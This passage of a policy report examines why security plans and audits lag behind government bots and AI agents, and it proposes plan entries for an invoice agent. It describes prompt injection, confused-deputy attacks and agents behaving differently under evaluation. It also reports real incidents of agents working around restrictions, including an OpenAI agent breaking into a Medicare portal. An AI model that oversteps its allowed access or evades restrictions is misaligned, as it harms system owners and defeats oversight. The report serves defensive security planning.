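| Answers suppliers' emails | Day 60 | Day 200 (test) | 140 |
| Looks for duplicate payments | Day 90 | Day 150 (retired) | 60 |
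| Issues refunds | Day 170 | Day 200 (test) | 30 |
| **Total** | | | **430** |

The exposure is 430 agent-days. If the agency had launched all four agents on day 0 and still retired the third on day 150, the exposure would have been 750 agent-days, although the wait for a test would still have been 200 days.

Moving the test forward to day 100 would cut the first three agents' contributions to 100, 40 and 10 days of exposure. It would miss the refund agent, which does not exist until day 170. That agent adds 30 days by day 200 and continues to add more until somebody tests it. An organisation that keeps launching agents therefore needs repeated tests to keep its exposure down, however early the first one is.

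By a rough calculation, the real bots had run for six bot-months before the audit began in one programme and more than 1,000 in the other. When TIGTA started work in September 2019, the contracting bot had been live for about four months and the chatbot for two. GSA had over 70 bots by about September 2020 and had retired 24 by December 2022. Even if all 24 came from the original 70, at least 46 bots had been running for about two years when the security audit began in October 2022. The GSA total assumes that the agency's count was right and that nobody independent had tested those bots earlier. It excludes any use before September 2020 and every bot that GSA launched afterwards.

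Exposure gives an agent that reads a staff directory the same weight as one that issues refunds, so it is best to report high-risk agents separately. It also depends on what an organisation counts as one agent. The exposure from HUD's three bots in a single process could triple depending on whether the IT office or the users counted them.

### Is there a typical lag?

The cases are too few and too unusual to give a typical figure. The median for the three agencies' bots is HUD's 36 months, but adding a fourth agency could change it by a year or more. The auditors also asked different questions, and all the audits come from one national government.

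A larger collection of published audits would still be misleading, because it would include only programmes that auditors had reached. Leaving out the programmes still waiting makes the average lag look shorter than it is, most of all for new technology. If an AI pilot began in January 2026, any audit of it published by December 2026 must have a lag of under a year. The SBA's eight months could therefore be the first of many quick findings or just the only one quick enough to have appeared. But auditors may choose programmes that are large, old or already in trouble, which could make the published lags longer than usual for similar programmes.

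How long auditors take once they start is somewhat better established. Fieldwork and reporting together took 12 months at the IRS, 15 at HUD, 20 in GAO's work on the SBA and 22 in the GSA security audit. The waits before the three bot audits began varied much more, from 4 months to 57. If those auditors had started on the day the first bot went live and worked at the same speed, the public would still have waited at least a year for their reports.

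Federal agencies' use of AI more than doubled from 2023 through 2024, according to US Chief Information Officers Council figures cited by GAO. If agents spread at that rate and a full audit took a year, most of the agents in use when the audit was published would have been deployed after it began.

To estimate a typical lag properly, researchers would need a list of all agents or programmes with the date each went live, including those that no auditor has examined. They could then use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who are still alive when a study ends, to include the unfinished waits. Inventories of AI uses could in principle supply the list, but the SBA's omitted a pilot that its inspector general considered high-impact. Gliddon (2026) reported in *NSW Audit Office finds agency legacy system cybersecurity risk* that many of the 26 large agencies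 examined by auditors in the Australian state of New South Wales did not consistently register their AI uses.

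## Why do security plans and audits fall behind?

Public records point to six causes: divided ownership, requirements that agencies had no means to meet, incentives to deploy quickly, yearly audit planning, staff shortages and late technical standards. The evidence is strongest for the first two, because auditors found both at a named agency. For the other four, the evidence mostly shows that the condition exists, not how much delay it causes.

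### Divided ownership

A bot or agent usually belongs to one team and works in other teams' systems. Each system's owner keeps the security plan for that system, but only the team that owns the bot or agent knows all of its connections.

At GSA, none of the 16 plans that the auditors read had the required updates on bots, and the bot programme's security staff said they had no authority to get other people's plans updated. GSA's 2020 instructions to system owners, reproduced in the audit report by the GSA Office of Inspector General, covered 12 entries in the plan for a moderate- or high-impact system and five for a low-impact one. An owner had to explain, for example, whether a bot logged in with its own credentials or its custodian's, and when those credentials had to change. The manager of a payments database could hardly answer either question without asking the bot's team, and the manager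 of every other system the bot used would have to ask too.

Central offices at the SBA and HUD also lacked accurate information about the AI and bots in use elsewhere, although these gaps were in lists rather than in security plans.

This is strong evidence that divided ownership hinders security plans. It is less clear that a single owner would have done better, because GSA's bot programme also failed to carry out the annual reviews of its own bots, and those reviews did not depend on anyone else's plan.

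### Requirements without the means to meet them

GSA required custodians to check logs they could not open, and required monitoring that it never developed the ability to do. Managers called many of these duties unrealistic. They had an interest in saying so, but other government agencies had similar trouble with a rule on software accounts.

In May 2019, the acting director of the Office of Management and Budget required agencies to manage the digital identities of RPA tools and AI so that each was "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed" (Vought, 2019, *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management*). Agencies also had to be able to update and revoke this software's credentials.

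GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), a voluntary guide for all federal agencies, describes what happened when agencies tried to follow the rule. Most often, they used procedures designed for employees. Some created records that required details such as the location of the software's workstation, while procedures for employees might have no place for the name of its custodian. Other agencies ran the software under group or service accounts because the staff setting it up were unable or not authorised to give it its own account. This made the software harder to distinguish from other programs, when the rule was meant to make that easier.

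The playbook does not name or count the agencies, so it supports the GSA evidence but does not show how common the problem was. A lack of means does not explain every failure, since HUD's bot platform could store logs but nobody had noticed that it was not doing so.

### Incentives that reward adoption

Agencies often judge an automation programme by how much it automates. The GSA Office of Inspector General (2026) noted that GSA's 2020 financial report highlighted the number of bots the agency had and the working hours it said they saved. Neither figure would have been lower if a security plan had omitted a bot.

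The clearest written example is the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), issued on 9 January 2026. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to measure how quickly its priority projects deploy AI and report the results every month. Two of the seven projects are about AI agents. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems contribute to the mission. The memo lists authorisations to operate, along with testing and contracting rules, among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. It also sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

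Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth made the same point in a speech at SpaceX, saying the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A project manager therefore has to justify spending an extra month on a security plan, but can improve the figures that determine the budget by deploying early with a thin plan.

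This has limits. The memo calls for agent development that is "rapid and secure". It also promotes reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts an authorisation that another has already granted. This can save time without skipping the original assessment. The board cannot waive FISMA's yearly evaluation, because Congress put it in law. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) notes that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 also sets binding requirements for AI cybersecurity.

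The memo is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weak evidence that it leaves plans unwritten. The memo came years after the bot programmes at GSA, HUD and the IRS, so it cannot explain their delays, and no published audit has yet shown its effect on the department's agents. The link between the incentive and missing paperwork is closer at USDA. Government Executive reported that USDA had put using AI ahead of setting up controls for it, and USDA's inspector general found 73 AI uses with no authorisation. But USDA might have neglected the paperwork even without pressure to hurry.

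### Yearly audit planning

Inspectors general usually choose most of their audits once a year. An audit of a new technology has to compete with audits of known problems for a place in the plan, and it may not get one until somebody sees the risk. The GSA Office of Inspector General put the bot audit in its fiscal year 2022 plan because bots can make thousands of changes so quickly that errors are hard to catch in time.

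The 57 months between the start of GSA's programme and the start of the audit show how much of the wait the calendar could explain:

| Period | Months | What happened at the end |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 to June 2020 | 29 | The Federal RPA Community of Practice published its guide describing the risk |
| June 2020 to October 2021 | 16 | Fiscal year 2022 began, with the audit in the plan |
| October 2021 to October 2022 | 12 | The auditors started work |

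If a technology just misses one yearly audit plan, it can take up to a year to enter the next, and up to another year to be audited. Yearly planning could therefore account for about two of the nearly five years. The rest depends on when the auditors recognised the risk and how they ranked it against other subjects. The guide only roughly marks when the risk became visible, since the auditors may have known of it earlier.

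This evidence is thin because it comes from one audit, and the auditors gave their reason in a single sentence. The IRS case also counts against yearly planning as a major cause, because TIGTA publishes an annual audit plan too, yet it began examining the contracting bot four months after deployment.

FISMA's yearly evaluation could in principle find bots sooner, because it takes place whether or not anyone chooses bots as a subject. But the GSA Office of Inspector General's evaluation for fiscal year 2024 tested ten systems, five run by GSA and five by contractors. To find a bot, an evaluator would have had to pick one of the 21 GSA systems that bots used and then notice an account that the system's plan might not mention.

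### Too few skilled staff

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at USDA, said at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what an AI system does, was "untenable". He blamed cuts that had left USDA without the resources and contract support for it, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Rojas wants agents to do the work and then report back to staff.

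Rojas said that agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. An agency should let them run without a person only if it has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and has a strong "demilitarised zone", a buffer network between its internal systems and the outside world. Rojas said that USDA has such a zone. The risk management condition looks harder to meet, because the inspector general had reported missing authorisations five months earlier.

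Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. Phogat supports human review and argued that people remain responsible for the consequences of the tools they hand over.

Rojas's remark is weak evidence about plans and audits because it concerns the people who would check an agent's work, not directly those who write or audit security plans. Will reports no staff numbers from him, and the word "anymore" in Rojas's complaint suggests a recent shortage, which would not explain delays from 2018 to 2024.

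Agencies show other signs of strain. The Library of Congress often receives more proposals for its AI test environment than it can support, according to its director of digital strategy, Natalie Buda Smith. GSA's security officials cited resources as well as authority when explaining why they had not got the plans updated. To establish how much staffing matters, researchers would have to compare the audit lag at agencies with different numbers of security staff and auditors per agent. Even a shortage would be a poor excuse for leaving the smallest tasks undone, such as giving a custodian permission to read a log.

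### Late technical standards

NIST is writing control overlays that would adapt its standard catalogue of controls to AI. Two of its staff, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), explained in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* that these are needed because existing guidelines for AI are often very general, and organisations want ones that an assessor can check consistently. To write an overlay, NIST takes a typical use of AI, lists the attacks it faces, matches them to controls in the catalogue and adjusts those controls where necessary.

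The project has moved slowly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | NIST publishes a concept paper that includes overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems |
| 8 January 2026 | NIST publishes an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI |
| 20 October 2026 | NIST renames the project from COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) to COSIS (Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems) |

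The concept paper, which NIST (2025) announced with a call for comments, also proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI and AI developers. NIST then hoped to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Instead it produced the January outline, in which NIST (2026) set a new target of April to June 2026 for the first drafts. The outline covers systems that predict equipment failures or screen job applicants, and puts agents in the last of five planned volumes. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

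The October name change followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 directing federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". After the update of 20 October, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as "proposed", and neither has been published even as a draft. Almost four months after the deadline for the first drafts, the only overlay text on the page was the January outline for predictive AI.

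Other standards for agents are also at an early stage. NIST's work on agents' identities had reached the second post of a blog series by 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI that focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The overlays use the catalogue's 2025 edition to match attacks to controls, so the agent overlay may have to wait for the new edition or be revised afterwards.

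The overlays' lateness is well documented, but its effect on security plans is less certain. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays, so an agency can write a plan for an agent without them.

### Rules that already applied to software

Missing guidance excuses only part of the delay, because existing controls already covered accounts used by software. The account management control covers service accounts, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings*. The least privilege control, which limits each account to the access its task needs, applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", according to the text reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. That description fits both an invoice bot and an agent that cancels duplicate payments.

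These rules weaken GSA's argument that there was no federal guidance on bots. Vought's memo named RPA tools in May 2019, 16 months after GSA started its programme. It covered identities and access rather than a whole security plan, but those were among the subjects missing from GSA's plans. GSA also helped write the January 2021 playbook, which told agencies to name a custodian for most software workers, review their access regularly and remove it when the work ends. The playbook was mainly about software that makes decisions, so it did not clearly cover GSA's simplest bots. Even so, GSA could reasonably blame a lack of guidance for gaps in its plans during the first year or so, but much less after that.

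The missing overlays may add less than one might expect. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be "largely" similar to those for any other software. A table in the January outline shows how NIST would adjust 11 sample controls. NIST would add explanation to all 11 and, for one, suggest a value for the organisation to fill in, but it would not change the wording of any requirement. The sample is incomplete and covers only predictive AI, so the agent overlay could make larger changes.

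An agency that deploys an agent today can therefore list the agent's account, limit its access and name the person responsible. It has a better excuse for being unsure about attacks specific to agents, such as a supplier's email with hidden instructions that lead the agent to approve a false invoice. The agency can still record this risk in the plan and let the authorising official decide whether to accept it.

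### Is some lag reasonable?

Auditors can't test some controls until they have an operating record to examine. For example, they can't test whether an agency removes access for retired bots until it has retired some. A very early audit may also describe a programme that soon changes greatly, as the SBA's use of AI did.

But a useful record doesn't have to be long. GSA's security evaluation for fiscal year 2024 covered eight months of operation, from October 2023 to May 2024. An auditor could have found several of the failures in the bot audit without any record. On the day a bot goes live, an auditor can check whether the system's plan mentions it, whether its custodian can open the logs and whether anyone can monitor it. Missed weekly log checks would show up within a month.

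Auditors would have had to wait longest to test the annual reviews. For bots already running when GSA issued its March 2020 policy, the first reviews were due by the end of March 2021, so auditors could have found that they were missing 18 months before the audit began. The need for a record might justify delaying an audit by about a year, but GSA's bots ran for almost five years without one.

A stronger defence of the auditors is that they have limited time and should spend it where the risk is greatest. A programme with a handful of bots that copy public data can reasonably wait behind a payroll system with known faults. But to set these priorities well, auditors need to know how many bots or agents there are and what they can do, and the security plans that should have included this information were often incomplete. Neither defence excuses the missing entries, since the people who write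 a security plan can describe an agent's accounts and connections without an operating record.

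## Why is a security plan written for bots not enough for AI agents?

A good security plan for a bot lists its accounts and connections, but a plan for an agent needs more. Suppose the agency with the payments database has an accurate plan for its invoice bot, then replaces the bot with an agent that handles disputed invoices. If the agency changed only the names in the plan, each entry would still look correct. But the entries rest on six assumptions: somebody knows the steps in advance, the connections are fixed, the inputs are data and not instructions, the version is stable, each actor has one account, and the same input produces the same behaviour. All six are less reliable for agents, and an organisation can restore some, but not all, of them by restricting the agent.

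The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes the risks. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one of the six, announced the guidance on 1 May 2026. The scenarios in the guidance are hypothetical, so they help explain how agents can fail but don't show how often they do.

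### Steps and connections

A bot's developer writes down every step before the bot runs. GSA's approval package for a bot included a video of it running, which made sense because the next run would look much the same. An agent starts from a goal and works out the steps itself. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible, for example, might switch off security updates because installing them requires a restart. This would meet the goal but leave the server open to attack.

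The plan's entry for the disputed-invoice agent might read "cancels duplicate payments". The agent could compare invoice numbers, write to the supplier for an explanation, or act on whichever email arrived last. The entry would cover all three methods, even though their risks are very different.

Connections are a similar problem. A bot connects only to the systems in its script, so the plan can have an entry for each one. An agent usually has a set of tools, such as programs that search the web, send email or query a database. A web search tool might take up one line in the plan but give the agent access to much of the internet. The agent also chooses between tools partly by reading their descriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers can publish malicious tools under names that resemble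 legitimate ones.

The agency can largely fix this by allowing only approved tools and blocking every other connection, although this makes the agent less useful. But even a complete list of connections doesn't show how the agent will combine them. If it can read suppliers' bank details and send email, it could leak those details using only approved connections. A bot could do the same only if a developer had written the two steps in sequence, where a reviewer could have seen them.

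### Inputs that contain instructions

The assumption about inputs is the hardest to restore. If a supplier's invoice includes the sentence "approve this payment immediately", an invoice bot copies the text into a field or ignores it. A dishonest supplier can get the bot to enter a false amount but can't make it perform a different task.

Most agents run on a large language model, an AI model trained on text. The model receives its operator's instructions and the supplier's email together, as text, and may follow an instruction in the email. This is called prompt injection. The guidance gives the example of a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Such instructions can also reach an agent through web pages or its own tools' output.

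For a bot, a plan entry such as "incoming email from suppliers" describes a flow of data, and the agency mainly has to consider whether the data are accurate and confidential. For an agent, the same entry means that anyone who can email the agency can try to influence an account that cancels payments, and the plan's summary of users would not include these people.

Filters catch some malicious instructions, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say only that strong input controls "can partially mitigate" the common risks. An agency using an AI agent therefore has to assume that some malicious instructions will get through, and limit the damage the agent's account could do.

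Memory makes the problem last longer, because many agents store notes from one task and read them during later ones. If a supplier's false claim about its bank details gets into the notes, it could affect a payment weeks later, when nobody is looking at the original email. A diagram drawn for bots would probably show the memory as one more storage component inside the authorisation boundary, and a reader could easily assume everything in it is trustworthy.

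### Versions, accounts and repeatability

A bot changes when a developer edits its script, and the agency can review the edit. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, which often comes from an outside supplier. An update to the model could change how the agent handles a borderline dispute without any action by the agency. The agency may be able to insist on a fixed version, and the guidance recommends keeping the means to return to an earlier one. These measures mostly let the agency review model changes before they take effect, until the supplier withdraws the fixed version. They help less with the agent's memory, which changes every time the agent uses it.

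The assumption that each actor has its own account was already weak for bots, since GSA's attended bots worked under their custodians' accounts. But an unattended bot's account identified a particular script. Some agents can create sub-agents to do parts of a task, and if these share the first agent's account, the log won't show which of them acted. The six agencies advise giving every agent its own identity, which would make them distinguishable in the log.

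A security plan written for bots doesn't deal with an agent that works for many people. The guidance mentions a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, even though it needs only those of the person asking. An employee could use it to find out about a meeting they have no right to see, and the calendar system might record only that the bot viewed it. To trace the request, the organisation would also have to record who made it.

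Repeatability matters most for the assessment. A bot with a fixed script that handles an invoice correctly today will handle the same invoice correctly tomorrow, provided the systems around it haven't changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent can respond to identical prompts with different actions, because the model's output is partly random and the surrounding information varies.

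A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence for an agent. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent tests, a standard approximation puts the upper limit on its true error rate, with 95% confidence, at

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

After 50 clean tests, the error rate could still be about 6%. After 300, it could be 1%, and an agent that handles 10,000 disputes a year would then make 100 wrong decisions. These estimates assume that the tests resemble real work, which may not be true because, according to the guidance, agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

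### The guidance's five categories of risk

The six agencies group the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario:

| Category | What can go wrong | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker uses its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for example by checking permissions only at start-up | An attacker gets into a customer support agent through its scheduling component, then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds |
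| Behaviour | An agent does something harmful that its developers didn't intend, or that someone has tricked it into doing | A malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing tasks to each other until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's invented results as true |
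| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a mistaken payment approval, and their separate logs don't show where the error began |

Privilege and behaviour risks overlap. The agent that deleted the firewall logs could write to the whole file system, and nothing stopped it from accepting such a request from someone outside the privileged IT group. Tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion, so it was as much a failure of privilege as of behaviour. The agent that switches off security updates is a clearer example of a behaviour risk, because it can do so without anyone attacking or misleading it.

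A traditional security plan describes one system at a time, so it covers structural and accountability risks least well. Each agent in the overloaded group might have an accurate plan, but the failure comes from how the agents work together, which may not be any single system owner's responsibility. GSA had trouble getting plans updated for a single bot programme, and plans for a group of agents that pass work to each other would presumably be harder to keep up to date.

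### The procurement agent

In the guidance's procurement scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To save time, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.

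An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and so gains all the agent's access. The attacker sends the agent carefully written requests that get it to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with little access gets a trusted program to do what they couldn't do themselves. The organisation takes longer to notice because the logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its job.

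A good security plan written for bots would have caught part of this, because giving software too much access is an old mistake. The plan would have listed the agent's access to the financial systems, email and contracts, and an assessor applying least privilege should have asked why an agent that approves purchases could also rewrite contracts. The baseline monitoring that GSA planned for its bots might also have helped, but it was meant to detect unusual amounts of data, so it could have missed an attacker who altered one large payment.

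A security plan written for bots would probably have missed the tool's importance. The tool's own data and functions were low-risk, but it was connected to an agent that could approve payments. The plan would also have had no obvious place to record the other agents' growing trust in the procurement agent, which developed after deployment and might not have required any new accounts.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. By this standard, the procurement agent should never have gone live, and the agent that cancels duplicate payments might not meet it either.

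Many organisations are unlikely to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, as the guidance advises. The National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, is part of the Pentagon, whose AI strategy makes agents a priority. The advice is sensible for an organisation that can't yet control what its agents do, but security plans will also have to cover agents that do riskier and more sensitive work.

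### Agents that reached other people's systems

In 2026, agents run by two AI developers reached government websites whose owners had never approved them. The agents were running in evaluations, training or internal use, and were not products that an ordinary organisation had deployed.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government body. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another body, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described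 its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

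The second case involved a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages when it used the site's form to say that it might have information about a killing. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, which was 81 days after the agent submitted it.

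Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar behaviour, and says that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic took longer to discover some other incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one of its models gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026. Anthropic didn't identify the incident until August at the earliest.

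The owners of the two government websites could not have listed these agents in their security plans, because they didn't know the agents existed. The sites relied on the controls that apply to any visitor. In Philadelphia the tip ended up as spam, so an ordinary safeguard may have been enough. In Australia the portal had a weakness that a human attacker might also have found.

A plan that recorded only the agent's task and account would have given little warning of a break-in, because researching medical spending sounds harmless. A bot that can't get the data it needs normally stops with an error message. According to Fortune, Anthropic's October report described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI's agent appears to have done something similar when it moved from one government body to the next. A plan for an agent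 therefore has to cover what happens when the agent can't finish its task, which a plan for a bot could usually leave out.

These cases can't show how likely an ordinary company's agent is to do the same, because the OpenAI agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models and the review that found the breach covered an enormous number of runs. They are better evidence about delay, since both owners learned of the incidents from the developer almost three months later. Organisations that plan a connection normally agree whom to contact about a security incident, but here no connection was planned. The Australian government now intends to set up a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cyber security incidents "rapidly".

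### What carries over from bots

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations manage the security of agents within existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because agents run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the usual threats. Much of a good security plan for a bot is therefore still useful for an agent.

The security plan for every system an agent can enter should cover the agent's accounts, just as it should cover a bot's. Most of the GSA plans in the audit did not do this adequately for bots, and the same omission would be more serious for an agent that decides for itself how to use an account.

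Each agent also needs a named owner, whose job is harder than a bot custodian's. A custodian can check a bot's work against its script, but the owner of the disputed-invoice agent has to judge whether it should have accepted a supplier's account. Someone who understands invoices may therefore be a better owner than someone who understands software.

Logs remain essential, although according to the guidance an agent's logs can be very long, repetitive and hard to interpret. For a bot, a record of each action is often enough because the reason for the action is in the script. An agent's log also has to preserve the email or other input that led to an action, such as cancelling a payment, or an investigator may never learn why the agent took it.

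Removing access works much as before, but there is more to remove. When the agency retires the disputed-invoice agent, it has to close the agent's database and email accounts, cancel the keys to its tools and end its developers' access. It also has to deal with the agent's memory, which may still contain suppliers' bank details.

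## What should a security plan say about an AI agent before it goes live?

Suppose the agency with the payments database wants to replace its invoice bot with an agent. The agent will read emailed invoices, match each one to a purchase order and prepare a payment, which a supervisor will approve or reject. GSA's 2020 bot policy gave system owners a table of controls to revise when a bot started using their system. All of them matter for an agent too, but the table has no entry for an agent's model, its memory or the untrusted text it reads.

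The plan should first record why the agency wants an agent at all. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the six cyber security agencies' guidance, recommends considering other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including cutting out low-value steps. For example, the agency could ask suppliers to type their invoices into a web form and use the agent only for those who won't. The guidance also advises against giving agents sensitive tasks, which almost certainly include preparing payments. An agency that goes ahead anyway should give its reasons in the plan, so that the authorising official knows it is departing from the advice before accepting the risk.

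### GSA's table, adapted for an agent

The GSA Office of Inspector General reproduced the table in its audit. It covers six controls and six "enhancements", which are stricter additions to the controls. The version below omits the enhancements because their instructions mostly repeat those for the controls. The second column summarises GSA's instructions. The last two columns are new, and the sample answers would go in the plan for the payments database. An authenticator is a password, key or other proof of identity.

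| Control | GSA's instruction for bots | Question an agent adds | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account management (AC-2) | Include bots, and explain any difference in how the system manages their accounts | Could the agent create accounts or borrow someone else's? | The agent has one account, owned by the head of accounts payable. It can't create others. The account expires after 90 days unless the owner renews it. |
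| Least privilege (AC-6) | If a bot's privileges differ from its custodian's, describe how the system handles them | What is the worst the agent could do by combining its permissions? | It can look up supplier names and numbers and create up to 200 draft payments a day. It can't approve payments or change supplier records. |
| Identification (IA-2) | State whether bots use their own identifiers, their custodians' or a named "Robot User" | Can the log distinguish the agent from its sub-agents and from the people it works for? | The agent always logs in as itself. It has no sub-agents and works only for accounts payable. |
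| Authenticators (IA-5) | Describe how staff manage the bots' authenticators, especially when they change them | Can the model read the key? | No. A separate program holds the key, adds it to each request and replaces it every 30 days. |
| Rules of behaviour (PL-4) | Link to the rules for bot custodians | Which rules apply to the owner, and what instructions does the agent receive? | The owner has signed the custodian rules. The plan links to version 1.0 of the agent's instructions. |
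| Protected transmission (SC-8) | State whether bots use existing means of transmission or new ones | What leaves the agency each time the model runs? | The agent sends the invoice's text, which may include bank details, to the model provider over an encrypted connection. The provider must delete it within 30 days. |

GSA's instruction on least privilege calls for an explanation only when a bot's privileges differ from its custodian's. An agent with all of a supervisor's permissions would therefore need no explanation if that supervisor were its custodian. This gap matters more for agents than for bots, because a bot's script limits what it does with its permissions. The entry for an agent should start from the task and justify each permission separately.

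Rules of behaviour also work differently for an agent. An agency can discipline a custodian who breaks them, but it can only give an agent instructions and hope that it follows them. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide mainly for organisations that train or test agents, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend telling an agent clearly what its task and limits are. They also recommend designing controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The plan should therefore treat the agent's instructions as a record of what the agency wants, and name a technical block for anything the agent must never do.

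### What the table leaves out

The next table gives the rest of the invoice agent's entry. Most of the control numbers come from NIST's January 2026 outline for predictive AI, because NIST hasn't published its agent overlay. Separation of duties (AC-5) and the incident response plan (IR-8) come from NIST's general catalogue. Applying these controls to an agent is an adaptation, and an agency could reasonably put some entries elsewhere. The last column shows whether software could compare the entry with the live system.

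| Entry | Control | Sample answer | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and trigger | – | Prepare a correct draft for each invoice, and leave any that don't match a purchase order for a clerk. Start only when an email reaches the invoices mailbox. | Software, in part |
| Model and instructions | CM-2 | The exact version of the model, the instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools | Software |
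| Tools and data sources | CA-3 | Read the invoices mailbox and purchase orders, look up suppliers, create drafts. No web access and no outgoing email. | Software |
| Untrusted inputs | SI-10 | Emails, attachments and any purchase order comments that suppliers can edit | A person |
| Memory | SC-28 | Notes on the layout of suppliers' invoices, deleted after 30 days. No bank details. | Software, in part |
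| Sub-agents | CM-6 | None; the setting is off | Software |
| Forbidden actions | AC-3 | Approving payments, changing supplier records, and changing its own settings or logs. The systems concerned block each of these. | Software |
| Human approval | AC-5 | A supervisor sees the original invoice beside each draft, then approves or rejects it | Software, in part |
| Logging | AU-2 | The invoice, the versions in use and every tool call. The agent can't alter the log; its owner and the auditors can read it. | Software |
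| Model provider's changes | CM-3, CM-4 | No automatic updates. The provider gives 30 days' notice, and the agency repeats its tests before switching. | Software, in part |
| Incidents | IR-8 | Severity levels, a duty officer, and contacts for suppliers and outside agencies | A person |
| Shutdown | SI-17 | Any supervisor can stop the agent, and clerks take over its work | Software, in part |

NIST's outline assumes a moderate-impact system. If the payments database is high-impact, the agency has to start from the stricter standard set.

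According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition, designing an agent system includes defining its goals and its triggers (the conditions under which it acts). A goal of preparing correct drafts lets the agent leave unclear invoices for a clerk, whereas a goal of emptying the mailbox every day would encourage it to guess.

A security plan should identify an agent by its model version, its instructions and its harness, which is the software around the model. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has published separate guidance on how the harness affects security. As an example of how instructions matter, suppose someone changes "ask a clerk if the amounts differ" to "ask a clerk if the amounts differ by more than 5%". The agent could then accept a $4,000 overcharge on a $100,000 order, even though its model and permissions hadn't changed.

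**Tools and inputs.** The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to combine tight access controls with human oversight and sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment), according to Mascellino (2026) in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. For network access, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend keeping a list of permitted connections, blocking everything else where possible, and sending the remaining traffic through a monitored gateway. The tools entry can serve as that list if the agency adds the connection to the model provider.

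One control on NIST's list restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. The invoice agent can only partly follow it, because its job is to read outsiders' documents. The agency could reject email from unknown addresses, but a thief who took over a real supplier's mailbox would still get through.

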